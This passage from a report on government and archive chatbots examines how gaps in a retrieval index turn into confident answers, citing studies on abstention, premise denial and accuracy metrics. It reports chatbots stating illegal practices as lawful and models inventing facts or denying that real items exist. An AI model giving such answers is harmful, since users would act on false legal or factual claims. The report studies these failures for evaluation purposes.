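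Guidance reasonably leaves these things out, because officials write it to help people follow a procedure. A page about appeals that began with the department's record of mistakes would be harder to use. But the omissions become a problem when the same pages are the only source for a tool that people ask every kind of question. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) accurately tells users that the tool relies only on GOV.UK guidance, but they would have to know what guidance normally omits to realise that the tool's answers will omit it too.

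### Headings and weights

The software splits each page into chunks at its headings, from the second level to the sixth, so chunk length depends on how the page is written. In March 2025 the developers decided against using a Google service that could only split text by size, partly because their own method lets an answer link to the exact part of a page it came from. Their method also saves work, because when an editor changes a paragraph, the software compares the new chunks with the stored ones and recalculates vectors only where the text differs.

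This works well when each section makes sense alone. In an invented guide to a grant, a section called "Who can apply" might open the grant to anyone who is self-employed, while a later section, "If you started trading this year", requires new businesses to wait until April. A person reading down the page would see both. The model might receive only the first and answer that a plumber who started trading this year can apply today. Editors can prevent this by putting each exception next to its rule.

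The Government Digital Service team reviewed every document type on the site with content design specialists to set the weights that favour some types in the ranking. The team has described the purpose of the weights but not their values or the formula. If the software multiplied a chunk's similarity to the question by its weight, for example, a guide with a similarity of 0.80 and a weight of 1.2 would score 0.96. It would rank above a consultation response with a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 0.9, which would score 0.81 although its text was closer to the question.

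That is usually the right result. An old consultation may discuss a tax rule in almost the same words as the user's question, while the current guide gives the rule that Parliament eventually passed. But a weight set for typical questions will sometimes work badly for an unusual one, such as why the government changed the rule. The site's ordinary search engine has the same bias. DSIT's *GOV.UK site search* explains that its ranking depends partly on rules about which content types matter most to users. But a person using that search can scroll down to lower-ranked results, whereas the chatbot's model receives only the passages the software selects.

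### How large is Archibot's archive?

Many of the documents behind the European Parliament's Archibot, which the Parliament's website calls "Ask the EP Archives", come from paper, and the archive has to decide which are legible enough to use. The documents are historical, so nobody needs to replace them when a rule changes.

Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises access to over 2.1 million official documents, including resolutions, positions and negotiations between the European institutions. The archive goes back to 1952. Anthropic supplies the model, so this is a vendor's account of its own customer. The page is undated but appears to be from 2024, since it presents Claude 3.5 as a current model.

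Other reported figures are about five million items in the whole archive, and 75,000 files, out of 1.5 million, that had passed a quality check. The five million covers everything the Parliament holds, and an assistant may not search all of it. The 2.1 million is what Anthropic said the public could reach. The 75,000 probably reflects a stage of preparation, when staff had checked 5 per cent of a batch. Subtracting one figure from another would also be meaningless, because a file can contain several documents. None of these figures can safely be taken as the current size of the index.

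If Archibot searched only the 75,000 checked files, someone studying the Parliament would get answers based on whichever papers were in good condition or first in the queue. A clean printed resolution would be more likely to pass the check than a faint carbon copy of a committee's working notes, so the user would get the Parliament's final position without the argument that produced it. A search of all 2.1 million documents might include more of that argument, along with many more transcription errors.

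Archibot has also reportedly covered only some years and used at most ten documents for an answer. Ten documents are enough to find the resolution that first mentioned a subject, but not to count how often members raised whaling in the 1980s. The early years are even harder to search in English, which became an official language of the European Communities only in 1973. The system has to match an English question about the 1950s to passages in French, German, Italian or Dutch.

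### When a page changes

GOV.UK Chat's index changes all day. Whenever an editor publishes or alters a page, the site's publishing system sends a copy to a queue, and the chatbot's software collects it. The software first checks that it does not already hold a newer version, because messages can arrive out of order. It then checks that the page is in English, belongs to a supported type and has not been withdrawn. If the page meets all three conditions, the software updates the page's chunks in the index; otherwise, it deletes any that exist.

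According to *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), the developers chose the queue because it delivers changes almost instantly, while the alternative, a daily import from another database, could have been several days out of date. A delay of that length could lead to a fine for someone asking about a tax deadline.

The process can also leave gaps by accident. If the software hits an unexpected error, it discards the message without retrying, on the assumption that someone must fix the code first. The developers receive an error report, but until they act on it and resend the page, the index may keep an old version or lack the page entirely.

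When a department withdraws guidance, GOV.UK normally leaves the page up with a banner giving the date and often the reason, so a claimant challenging a decision from 2023 can still read the rule that applied then. But the chatbot can no longer answer from that rule, because its software has deleted the page's chunks.

The public can see even less when editors rewrite a page. GOV.UK pages list their main updates, but editors decide which ones to include. An unofficial tracker called govdiff compares versions word by word. It shows, for example, that in October 2025 the Government Digital Service replaced a reference to a private trial in the chatbot's privacy notice with one to iPhone test users. Outsiders have no similar way to track changes to the index. The system stores questions and answers for 12 months, so during that time staff could check what the chatbot told people before an edit.

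Most edits are harmless, and many correct mistakes. But the same process could also pick up changes made for political reasons. At the end of January 2025, US federal agencies removed thousands of web pages to comply with President Trump's order against what it called gender ideology. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, took down material on HIV, contraception and teenage health. Doctors for America, a physicians' group whose members used these pages in their work, sued. On 11 February, Judge John Bates ordered the government to restore the pages named in the case.

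An assistant connected to those sites the way GOV.UK Chat is connected to its own would have lost the pages within minutes and regained them about 11 days later. A doctor who asked about contraception during that time would have received an answer based on the remaining pages. The government also put notices on restored pages disowning anything in them that promoted "gender ideology". A chunk taken from the middle of such a page could reach the model without the notice, so the chatbot's users would not see that the page was disputed.

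In November, the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. It had previously written that studies show no link between them. In the new version, it wrote that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. No study can rule out every possible effect of a medicine, and the existing studies are strong. One followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

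The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, with a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Software that divides pages at headings could put this heading in the same chunk as a paragraph that casts doubt on it and leave the note in another chunk. If developers had instructed the model to rely only on the retrieved text, its answer would have had to follow either the heading or the paragraph, or report both.

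It is unknown whether any official assistant changed its answer in November 2025. Nobody appears to have published a test that put the same questions to a government assistant before and after an official page disappeared or changed. America.gov could not have been tested this way on the CDC's page, because it opened ten months after the page was rewritten. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. If the CDC's page was among them and still had its new wording, the chatbot never had the old version.

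An agency could easily run this test by saving a copy of its index each month and putting a fixed list of questions to the old and new copies. The expected answers would have to come from outside the agency's website. GOV.UK Chat's evaluators count a fact as accurate if GOV.UK supports it. That is a sensible way to catch facts a model has invented, but by the same standard a chatbot that repeated the CDC's new page would have scored well.

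### A copy that agencies cannot edit

To see what an agency published before a change, a researcher needs a copy that the agency does not control. The End of Term Web Archive, run by a group of libraries and archives, copies American federal websites at the end of presidential terms. It contains millions of documents, but until recently people looking for a PDF had to search enormous technical lists or rely on basic keywords.

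In *GovScape*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe a public search engine for PDFs that the archive collected in 2020, at the end of Trump's first term. They removed duplicates, which left 10,532,521 files, and then excluded those longer than 50 pages, which left 10,015,993 files with almost 71 million pages. Computing cost about $1,500 and storage roughly $1,000, so price is no longer much of an obstacle to indexing a government's documents independently.

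GovScape turns the text of each page into a vector, as GOV.UK Chat does with its chunks. It also turns an image of each page into a vector, using a model that places images and words in the same vector space. A user can therefore search for "redacted documents" and find pages with black bars, which an ordinary text index may not capture. GovScape returns documents and does not write an answer.

A PDF in GovScape stays there after an agency deletes it from its own website. A health leaflet that the CDC published in 2020 and removed in 2025 should still be there if it was a PDF and the archive's software found it. The CDC's old page on autism is missing because GovScape leaves out ordinary web pages. The collection dates from 2020, so it also lacks anything that agencies wrote in the following four years.

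The length limit also excluded 516,528 files. These were only about 5 per cent of the total, but each had at least 51 pages, so together they had more than 26 million, over a quarter of all the pages in the collection before that step. Long documents are often the ones in which an inspector or a commission sets out evidence in detail. Huang and colleagues also dropped pages with no embedded text, which would include many older documents scanned without character recognition. In an independent copy, the developers rather than the agency choose what to include.

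Few people have used GovScape so far. It received 1,679 distinct searches in its first three months, and most citizens with a question about a benefit or a vaccine would go to an official site first.

### The case for a narrow index

The clearest drawback of broader coverage is the loss of privacy. Employment tribunal decisions can describe someone's illness, their dismissal or the harassment they suffered at work. Anyone can look them up on the government's *Employment tribunal decisions* page, which warns that they "cannot be removed from GOV.UK". If the chatbot searched them, an employer could ask whether a job applicant had ever brought a claim and get a summary. Employers can already search for an applicant's name, but a chatbot would make this easier and could confuse two people with the same name.

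One of the original reasons for the filter has weakened. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) explains that the team removed pages with personal data so that the system could not send them to the language model. The prototype used a model run by an outside company, OpenAI. The present chatbot runs Anthropic's model inside accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and Anthropic has no access to the questions or the pages. The risk of showing one citizen's details to another still justifies removing names, but not appeal success rates, which identify nobody.

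Pages are also left out to keep the index current. Britain's tax-free personal allowance was £12,500 in the 2020-21 tax year and £12,570 the year after. Two pages that differ only in that number have nearly identical vectors, so search by meaning would not reliably tell the old one from the new. Deleting withdrawn pages solves this for most users, who want the current figure. A date on every chunk would also help the few who need an earlier figure, but it would add another way for the software to select the wrong year.

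The last argument is legal authority. An assistant that mixed official guidance with campaigners' leaflets and newspaper reports might give someone advice that no office would honour. Excluding first-level tribunal decisions is consistent with this reasoning, because an employment tribunal's ruling does not bind the next tribunal. But when the Upper Tribunal settles a point of law about benefits, lower tribunals and the department's staff have to follow it, even if the guidance has not yet been updated. If the filter removes these decisions, the chatbot is missing about 2,000 pages, some of which override the guidance it answers from.

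## How a gap in the index becomes an answer

Suppose the Upper Tribunal has overturned part of the benefits guidance, nobody has updated the page yet, and the filter has kept the tribunal's decision out of GOV.UK Chat's index. If a claimant asks about the rule, the software will find the outdated page and the model will summarise it accurately. The claimant will get a clear answer with a link to an official source, and no error message. Whether an assistant can do better depends on how its search ranks passages and on what the model does when those passages don't contain the answer.

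### The search always finds something

The software scores each chunk by its cosine similarity to the question, which reflects how close the two texts are in meaning. The score doesn't reflect whether the chunk is true, current or able to answer the question. The software then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. Developers choose k, which is often five or ten.

Many systems rank more than once. In a hybrid search, one list comes from matching words and another from matching meanings. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, merge the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that uses only a chunk's position in each. With the usual constant of 60, the formula is

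score(c) = 1 / (60 + position in list 1) + 1 / (60 + position in list 2)

A chunk that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it is a perfect match or just the least bad one in the index. A re-ranker can then reorder the best results, but it can't add chunks that the first search missed. One common type, a cross-encoder, is a neural network that reads the question and a chunk together, which is slower than comparing vectors but more precise. The Government Digital Service has experimented with hybrid search and cross-encoders for GOV.UK Chat, in addition to its weights for document types.

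None of these steps has a built-in way to signal that the right document is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which stores copies of pages and reports a miss when someone requests a page it doesn't hold.

Developers can set a minimum score, but this mainly catches questions that have nothing to do with the index. A passage on the right subject that lacks the one necessary fact is much harder to catch. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with SQuAD 2.0, a standard collection of questions about short passages, by counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This score ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one in 99.3 per cent of pairs, but above an unanswerable one that people had written about the same passage in only 57.3 per cent, where guessing would get 50. The test used shared words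 rather than vectors, but a vector also mostly captures what a text is about, so a cut-off on cosine similarity probably has the same weakness.

### Ten complaints among a thousand

Even documents that are in the index may never reach the model. Imagine an agency that inspects care homes and runs an assistant for the public. Its index holds 1,000 chunks from the agency's own reports and 10 from letters by residents and relatives who complained. Someone asks how the agency handles complaints, and the software selects five chunks. If similarity has nothing to do with who wrote a chunk, the five are in effect a random draw. The chance that at least one complainant is among them is

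1 − (1000/1010 × 999/1009 × 998/1008 × 997/1007 × 996/1006) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 per cent. Taking ten chunks would raise it to about 9.5 per cent, and the model would have to read 68 before the chance passed one half. Nobody has hidden the letters. They are scanned, indexed and open to everyone, but 19 times out of 20 the model would write its answer without seeing one.

In practice, similarity depends on who wrote a chunk, because officials and complainants use different words. The agency writes about "complaint-handling performance", while a daughter writes that nobody came when her mother rang the bell. If a question in everyday language makes each complainant's chunk 20 times as likely to be drawn as one of the agency's, the chance of including at least one complainant rises to about 60 per cent. If a question in official language makes each complainant's chunk only a fifth as likely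 to be drawn, the chance drops to about 1 per cent with the same index.

Connelly and colleagues advise users of History Lab's assistant, which searches declassified American documents, to "match the formal, bureaucratic tone of government documents". They give "CIA assessment of Soviet threat" as an example of a good query and "CIA feelings about Soviet union" as a bad one. They also recommend including dates and names, and breaking a complicated question into parts.

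This is good advice for finding what the CIA thought, since its analysts wrote assessments rather than feelings. But government files also contain petitions, intercepted letters and notes of what prisoners told interrogators, and these will tend to rank lower when the query is in official prose. The assistant is also instructed to write search queries suited to the collection, so it may translate a plainly worded question into official language without the user noticing. Someone looking for the people officials wrote about could ask twice, once in official language and once in the words those people might have used.

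### Four possible answers

Now suppose the care agency never indexed the complaints. A user asks what residents of a home called Hillside complained about and what the agency did. The search returns an inspection report that mentions complaints but doesn't describe them. The assistant might respond in four ways.

| Outcome | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Abstention | The available documents do not answer this question. |
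| Partial answer | The agency received 14 complaints and inspected Hillside in March 2019. The documents searched do not include the complaints themselves. |
| Filling in from training | Residents complained about understaffing and poor food, and the agency inspected the home. |
| Official side only | The agency received 14 complaints, inspected Hillside in March 2019 and found that it met the required standards. |

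The partial answer is the most useful because the user learns what the agency did and that the complaints exist elsewhere. Abstaining avoids error but doesn't tell the user about the inspection.

The invented complaints about staffing and food are hard to spot because residents of many homes make the same ones, and the model may even be right about Hillside. But a model's training data has gaps too. In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management (*The Presence of Absence*, 2026). All four left out Indigenous practices, which environmental scholars have documented extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material when Waddington pointed out the omission, so they had learned about it but did not include it at first. Waddington notes that only the people who need the tool least can see such failures.

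An assistant restricted to an index might not be able to supply the missing material even when a user asks for it. If the complaints are not in the index, a follow-up question will retrieve more of the agency's reports.

The answer that gives only the official side passes a groundedness check, which measures the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. It makes three claims, about the number of complaints and the inspection's date and result, and the report supports all three, so it scores 100 per cent. The answer about staffing and food also makes three claims, but the report supports only the one about the inspection, so it scores 33 per cent. The check detects invented claims well, but it can't detect an omission caused by a gap in the index, because it compares the answer only with the retrieved passages, and the complaints are missing from both.

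Some automated checks penalise an assistant for admitting that it lacks information. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested a popular metric, RAGAS faithfulness, on 20 answers already labelled by hand. Mohammadi had found no unsupported claims in five of them, but the metric gave all 20 less than full marks. It counts anything that isn't in the passages as unsupported, including a sentence such as "I don't have that information". A team that tuned its assistant to score well on this metric would have a reason to remove the second sentence of the partial answer about Hillside.

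### From "no records found" to "it did not happen"

An assistant may go further and deny that there were any complaints. Historians call this an argument from silence, which infers that something did not happen because it is not mentioned, and they usually treat it with suspicion. Frances Wood argued that Marco Polo never reached China, partly because his book does not mention tea, foot-binding or the Great Wall. Most historians are unconvinced, because much of today's wall had not yet been built and a traveller may leave out many things that later readers would want to know.

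It is reasonable to infer from a missing record that an event didn't happen if someone would have recorded the event, the record would have survived, and the search covered the place where it would be. For example, a complete register of births for a town can support the conclusion that nobody was born there on a particular day. When the Home Office told Windrush applicants that it could find "no trace" of them, at least two of these conditions had failed. Many people had never filled in a landing card, and the Home Office had destroyed the cards that existed.

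The conditions can be combined into a number. Let p be the chance that a search would find a record of the event if it had happened:

p = P(recorded) × P(survived, given recorded) × P(found, given survived)

If records hardly ever describe events that did not happen, a search that finds nothing changes the odds as follows:

odds after the search = odds before it × (1 − p)

In the invented dockyard from the start of this report, a decision at head office had a 53 per cent chance of reaching the assistant's answer, and a grievance on the quay had a 12 per cent chance. If a historian initially thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, an empty search lowers that probability to 32 per cent for a decision but only to 47 per cent for a grievance. For a birth in a register that catches 95 per cent of births, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent. The assistant would give the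 same message in all three cases, even though it is strong evidence about the birth and almost no evidence about the grievance.

A missing record can become a claim that something never happened, in small steps and without anyone lying. For example, a search returns five chunks, none of which mentions a complaint. The model writes that it found no complaints, which is true of those five chunks. An official then copies this into a briefing and shortens it to "there were no complaints".

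A model can also conclude on its own that something missing from its sources does not exist. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and measured it with questions about the video game Minecraft. They gave models a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025 and asked about things that appeared on the wiki only later, such as copper horse armour. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B answered that it would need to know whether copper armour existed, since the text named only the other four. Qwen3 32B, also working from retrieved pages, said that copper armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection, although in the real game it gives four points.

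Someone who asks about a newly created benefit could get the same kind of answer from an assistant with an old index. A person who has just read about the benefit in a newspaper will notice the error, but software that passes the answer on to another program probably won't detect it. Thakur and colleagues did not tell the models that the game might contain newer items, and they have not tested whether doing so would help. In a government assistant, one sentence in the prompt could tell the model the date of the index and the kinds of document it leaves out.

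### Do models notice that something is missing?

Researchers have spent several years testing whether models recognise that they lack an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer to the question from it, even if that answer is incorrect. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

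By this definition, the inspection report is sufficient to answer whether Hillside met the required standards, because it gives a definite answer, regardless of whose answer it is. Tests of this kind can therefore show whether a model notices a missing fact, but not whether it recognizes that the records lack a witness's account.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with those labels 93 per cent of the time, so the researchers used it to sort about 1,450 more questions from three public collections. They then compared how models answered with sufficient and insufficient text. When the text was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they also answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers came from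 training and some from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions.

Adding retrieved text also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 per cent to 18.6 per cent. Part of this drop is welcome, because the retrieved text contained many of the answers. But Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident than it should be.

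*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of situations, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. These included questions with false premises, questions that lacked a necessary detail and questions about events after the model's training. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly any better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at it than the versions without that training, and they sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar pattern with instructions for robots, where models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when they used more reasoning effort.

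These 2024 and 2025 tests used models that are now old. Later results are better in some respects, but they depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some in two settings, for a total of 40 combinations. On the 300 Minecraft questions that the wiki copy couldn't answer, the models correctly admitted ignorance 17.1 per cent of the time without retrieval and 56.4 per cent with it. Joren and colleagues saw the opposite effect, perhaps because the models in Thakur's test had almost no chance of having learned the answers, and only unanswerable questions counted.

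When models could ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4 per cent, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. More searching brings in more passages that look relevant, but when the needed document isn't in the index, they can only be about something similar. This is a warning for developers of archive assistants, who have good reasons to let a model search repeatedly.

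### What one sentence of instruction can do

Mohammadi's experiment is closer to the work of a public guidance assistant. Each question had three parts, and the models received reference material covering one, two or all of them. In one scenario, the three parts were whether a visa applicant must pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether it covers the family. Without instructions to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the parts that the material did not cover, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90 per cent. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to zero and 6 per cent respectively.

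The remaining errors were subtler. The models made cautious statements firmer, so "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". A stronger model, used as a judge, found these or similar added claims in 17 per cent of the covered parts for Haiku and 19 per cent for Llama. The study used only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect of the instruction is too large to be an accident of the sample.

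Telling a model not to answer when the documents lack the answer doesn't work equally well on every system. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40 and 99.3 per cent of these questions.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested commercial products in which the customer supplies the documents and the company runs the search and the model. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer. They asked each product those 18 questions three times, for 54 attempts per product. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and Google's 53 times, although both had instructions to decline when the documents did not help. CustomGPT.ai's product, which had no such instruction, answered nine times. The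 researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate 9 from 12. But the difference between 12 and 53 is very large, and those two products had the same documents and the same instruction.

Google's product got 33 of those 53 answers right because its model had learned them in training. These answers would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test. On an archive of unpublished files, answering from training would produce mostly invented answers.

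The most natural test of missing information comes from hospitals. Doctors wrote questions about patients' scans after reading only the referrals, so the radiologists' reports turned out not to answer a quarter of them. Citizens similarly ask an archive questions without knowing what its files contain. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 models 614 of these questions together with the reports. The table shows four of them.

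| Model | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Even when given the whole document, strong models answered roughly one in six of the questions they should have declined. An assistant that receives five chunks from a large archive has a harder task, because those chunks don't show whether the next one would have contained the answer.

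Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested some of the newest models, though without retrieval. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with an option to abstain, and then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. The largest increases, about 11 points each, were for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra abstained on 63 per cent of the questions even when the correct answer was there, while two other ChatGPT models almost never abstained. A small increase is partly understandable, because a model that hasn't learned an obscure finding can't detect that it is missing from the options. An assistant's model is in much the same position when its search leaves out a document it wasn't trained on.

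### Routing and partial answers in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat deals with some unsuitable questions before it writes an answer, in a step that Government Digital Service calls question routing. A language model reads the user's message and chooses a response strategy from a fixed set, depending on whether the message is, for example, a greeting, a request for personal advice or a question that GOV.UK content could answer. The router can help a user ask a clearer question, block harmful or irrelevant questions, and suggest another way forward when the chatbot can't give what the user wants. Separate safety checks screen the question and then the answer.

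The router sorts messages by what the user wants, not by whether the index contains it. "Can I appeal against this decision?" is a genuine question about government, so it should pass whether or not the relevant tribunal ruling is in the index. The model then has to detect any gap from the chunks it receives.

If GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot is supposed to give a partial one and guide the user to the most relevant guidance available. The team says that a partial response that acknowledges the limitation, or no answer at all, is better than misleading information. This is the right policy, but the chatbot's accuracy scores may not reward it. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and that answers rated inaccurate often cover only part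 of a question. A useful score would distinguish answers that wrongly leave out information GOV.UK contains from answers that correctly admit the information isn't there.

A partial answer also helps only if the user asks for the missing part. Suppose the woman who was refused a disability benefit asks how to appeal and how often appeals succeed. The guidance covers the procedure but not the success rate, so a good assistant would explain the procedure and admit that it has no figure. If she asks only how to appeal, the guidance covers her whole question, so no instruction about missing information would help. She may then give up without learning that most appeals that reach a hearing succeed.

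### The price of declining too often

Developers could make an assistant decline whenever it has the slightest doubt, but this has a cost too. Do Rosario and colleagues use a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points (this k is a penalty, not the number of chunks). If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. This is at least zero when

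p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the assistant should answer only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. A high penalty makes sense for tax deadlines, because a wrong date can lead to a fine. A historian looking for leads, who will check every document, might prefer a much lower one. A single threshold would suit neither use well. A developer also needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability that an answer is right, which fluency does not provide.

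Training a model to abstain tends to make it withhold good answers too. Thakur and colleagues compared a small model with Trust-Align 3B, a version trained to abstain. Correct abstention rose from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent, but the trained version attempted only 43.6 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Sinha and McDonald saw a milder effect when they added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. Their 13 models together gave 55 fewer false answers, but they also gave 272 fewer answers to answerable questions, and about three-quarters of those lost answers had been reasonably good.

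Retrieval that misses the right document can also keep a model from giving an answer it learned in training. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, reports that one model, Qwen3.6, abstained on 22.6 per cent of questions without retrieval and 74.9 per cent with it. When the search missed the relevant paper, the model treated the summaries it received as authoritative and declined to answer. A government assistant instructed not to use its training should behave this way, but its users then depend entirely on the search.

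The balance also differs between models. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude models were especially likely to decline questions they could have answered, yet Claude Opus 5 did this least of the 13 models that Sinha and McDonald tested. An office that replaces the model behind its assistant should therefore measure both kinds of error again.

A check separate from the model may be a better way to reduce false answers. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other models had also answered, which cut false answers by 4 percentage points with no measurable loss of overall quality. Chen and colleagues built a small program that checks whether the passages are sufficient before the main model writes anything. It ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones in 83.7 per cent of pairs, against 78.4 per cent for a frontier model given the same task, and took under 40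 milliseconds. Neither method can recover a missing record, but an assistant could use either one to decide when to send the user to an archivist or a caseworker.

If an assistant has nowhere else to send people, its caution mainly disadvantages those whom the records mention least. An assistant with a strict threshold for answering would still answer most questions about head office, because it has plenty of documents on that subject. It would decline far more of the questions about the quay. If a worker's grandchild asked about the strike, the assistant would correctly reply that the available documents were not enough.

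## What audits have measured and what they miss

An evaluator who compared the reply to the worker's grandchild with the index would find it correct, because the index has too little about the strike, but the reply still failed to give an answer that the strikers' families remember. Published tests of government assistants have mostly compared replies with the index rather than with what people remember. The most detailed accounts concern GOV.UK Chat, New York City's chatbot for business owners and the European Parliament's Archibot.

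### GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent

The British government ran two public pilots before it released GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used a test version of the government's phone app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from an earliest benchmark of 76 per cent to 90 per cent, and that the chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

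Staff reviewed only some of the answers, including 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app. Content designers and subject experts from the Government Digital Service and other departments judged the answers, and a language model also scored answers automatically. If the 90 per cent figure comes from the 1,338 app answers, its sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points either way. But the published account doesn't include how often the experts and the model disagreed.

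If the 90 per cent counts only questions the chatbot answered, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer. The satisfaction figures are much less certain. In a survey of app users, 73 per cent found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses the team lists for the app study. With so few responses, either figure could easily be off by more than ten points.

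For finding gaps, the most important limit is that both percentages cover only in-scope questions. The chatbot is designed not to answer beyond government guidance, so a question that the guidance fails to cover may count as out of scope and be excluded. The reviewed in-scope questions were only half of those that people asked in the app. Many of the others were probably greetings or requests about someone's own tax record, but some may have been reasonable questions that no page answers. The government could publish a sample of them, with personal details removed, at little expense to show what people want to know that GOV.UK doesn't tell them.

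Outsiders have tried the chatbot on a smaller scale, mostly with tax questions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes guidance for people who cannot afford a tax adviser, got encouraging answers to some simple questions. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to complete a tax return, and it mentioned that other factors might still require one. Overall, LITRG found lower accuracy than the government's 90 per cent, but its sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

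Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's essay, describes a more worrying omission in a test by The Times. The newspaper asked what would happen to tax-free childcare if someone's income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, a parent loses the benefit if their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000, so this person may have been right at the limit. The answer could have been correct about eligibility, but a parent who relied on it might have accepted another small rise and lost the benefit.

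GOV.UK's guidance gives that threshold, so an assessor comparing the answer with the guidance would notice the omission. The government's tests are well suited to catching this kind of mistake, but much less suited to identifying facts missing from the guidance itself.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website. In March 2024, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported on its answers to basic questions about employment, housing and consumer law. The chatbot had told them that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning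 NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*.

The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord fails to make repairs, it said no. The reporters asked twice in the same words and got two replies very different from the one the lawyer received. When they asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it said yes, although text just added to its page advised against this.

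The reporters judged the answers against the law rather than against the pages the chatbot answers from, which is the right standard for finding gaps. But without access to the system, they could not tell why an answer was wrong. The voucher rule may have been missing from a website written for shopkeepers, the search may have failed to find it, or the model may have failed to use it. They also asked only a few questions on subjects where mistakes would matter, so their results don't give an error rate.

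Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His administration added warnings and improved some answers but also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. In March 2025, the administration added content from 311, the city's information service.

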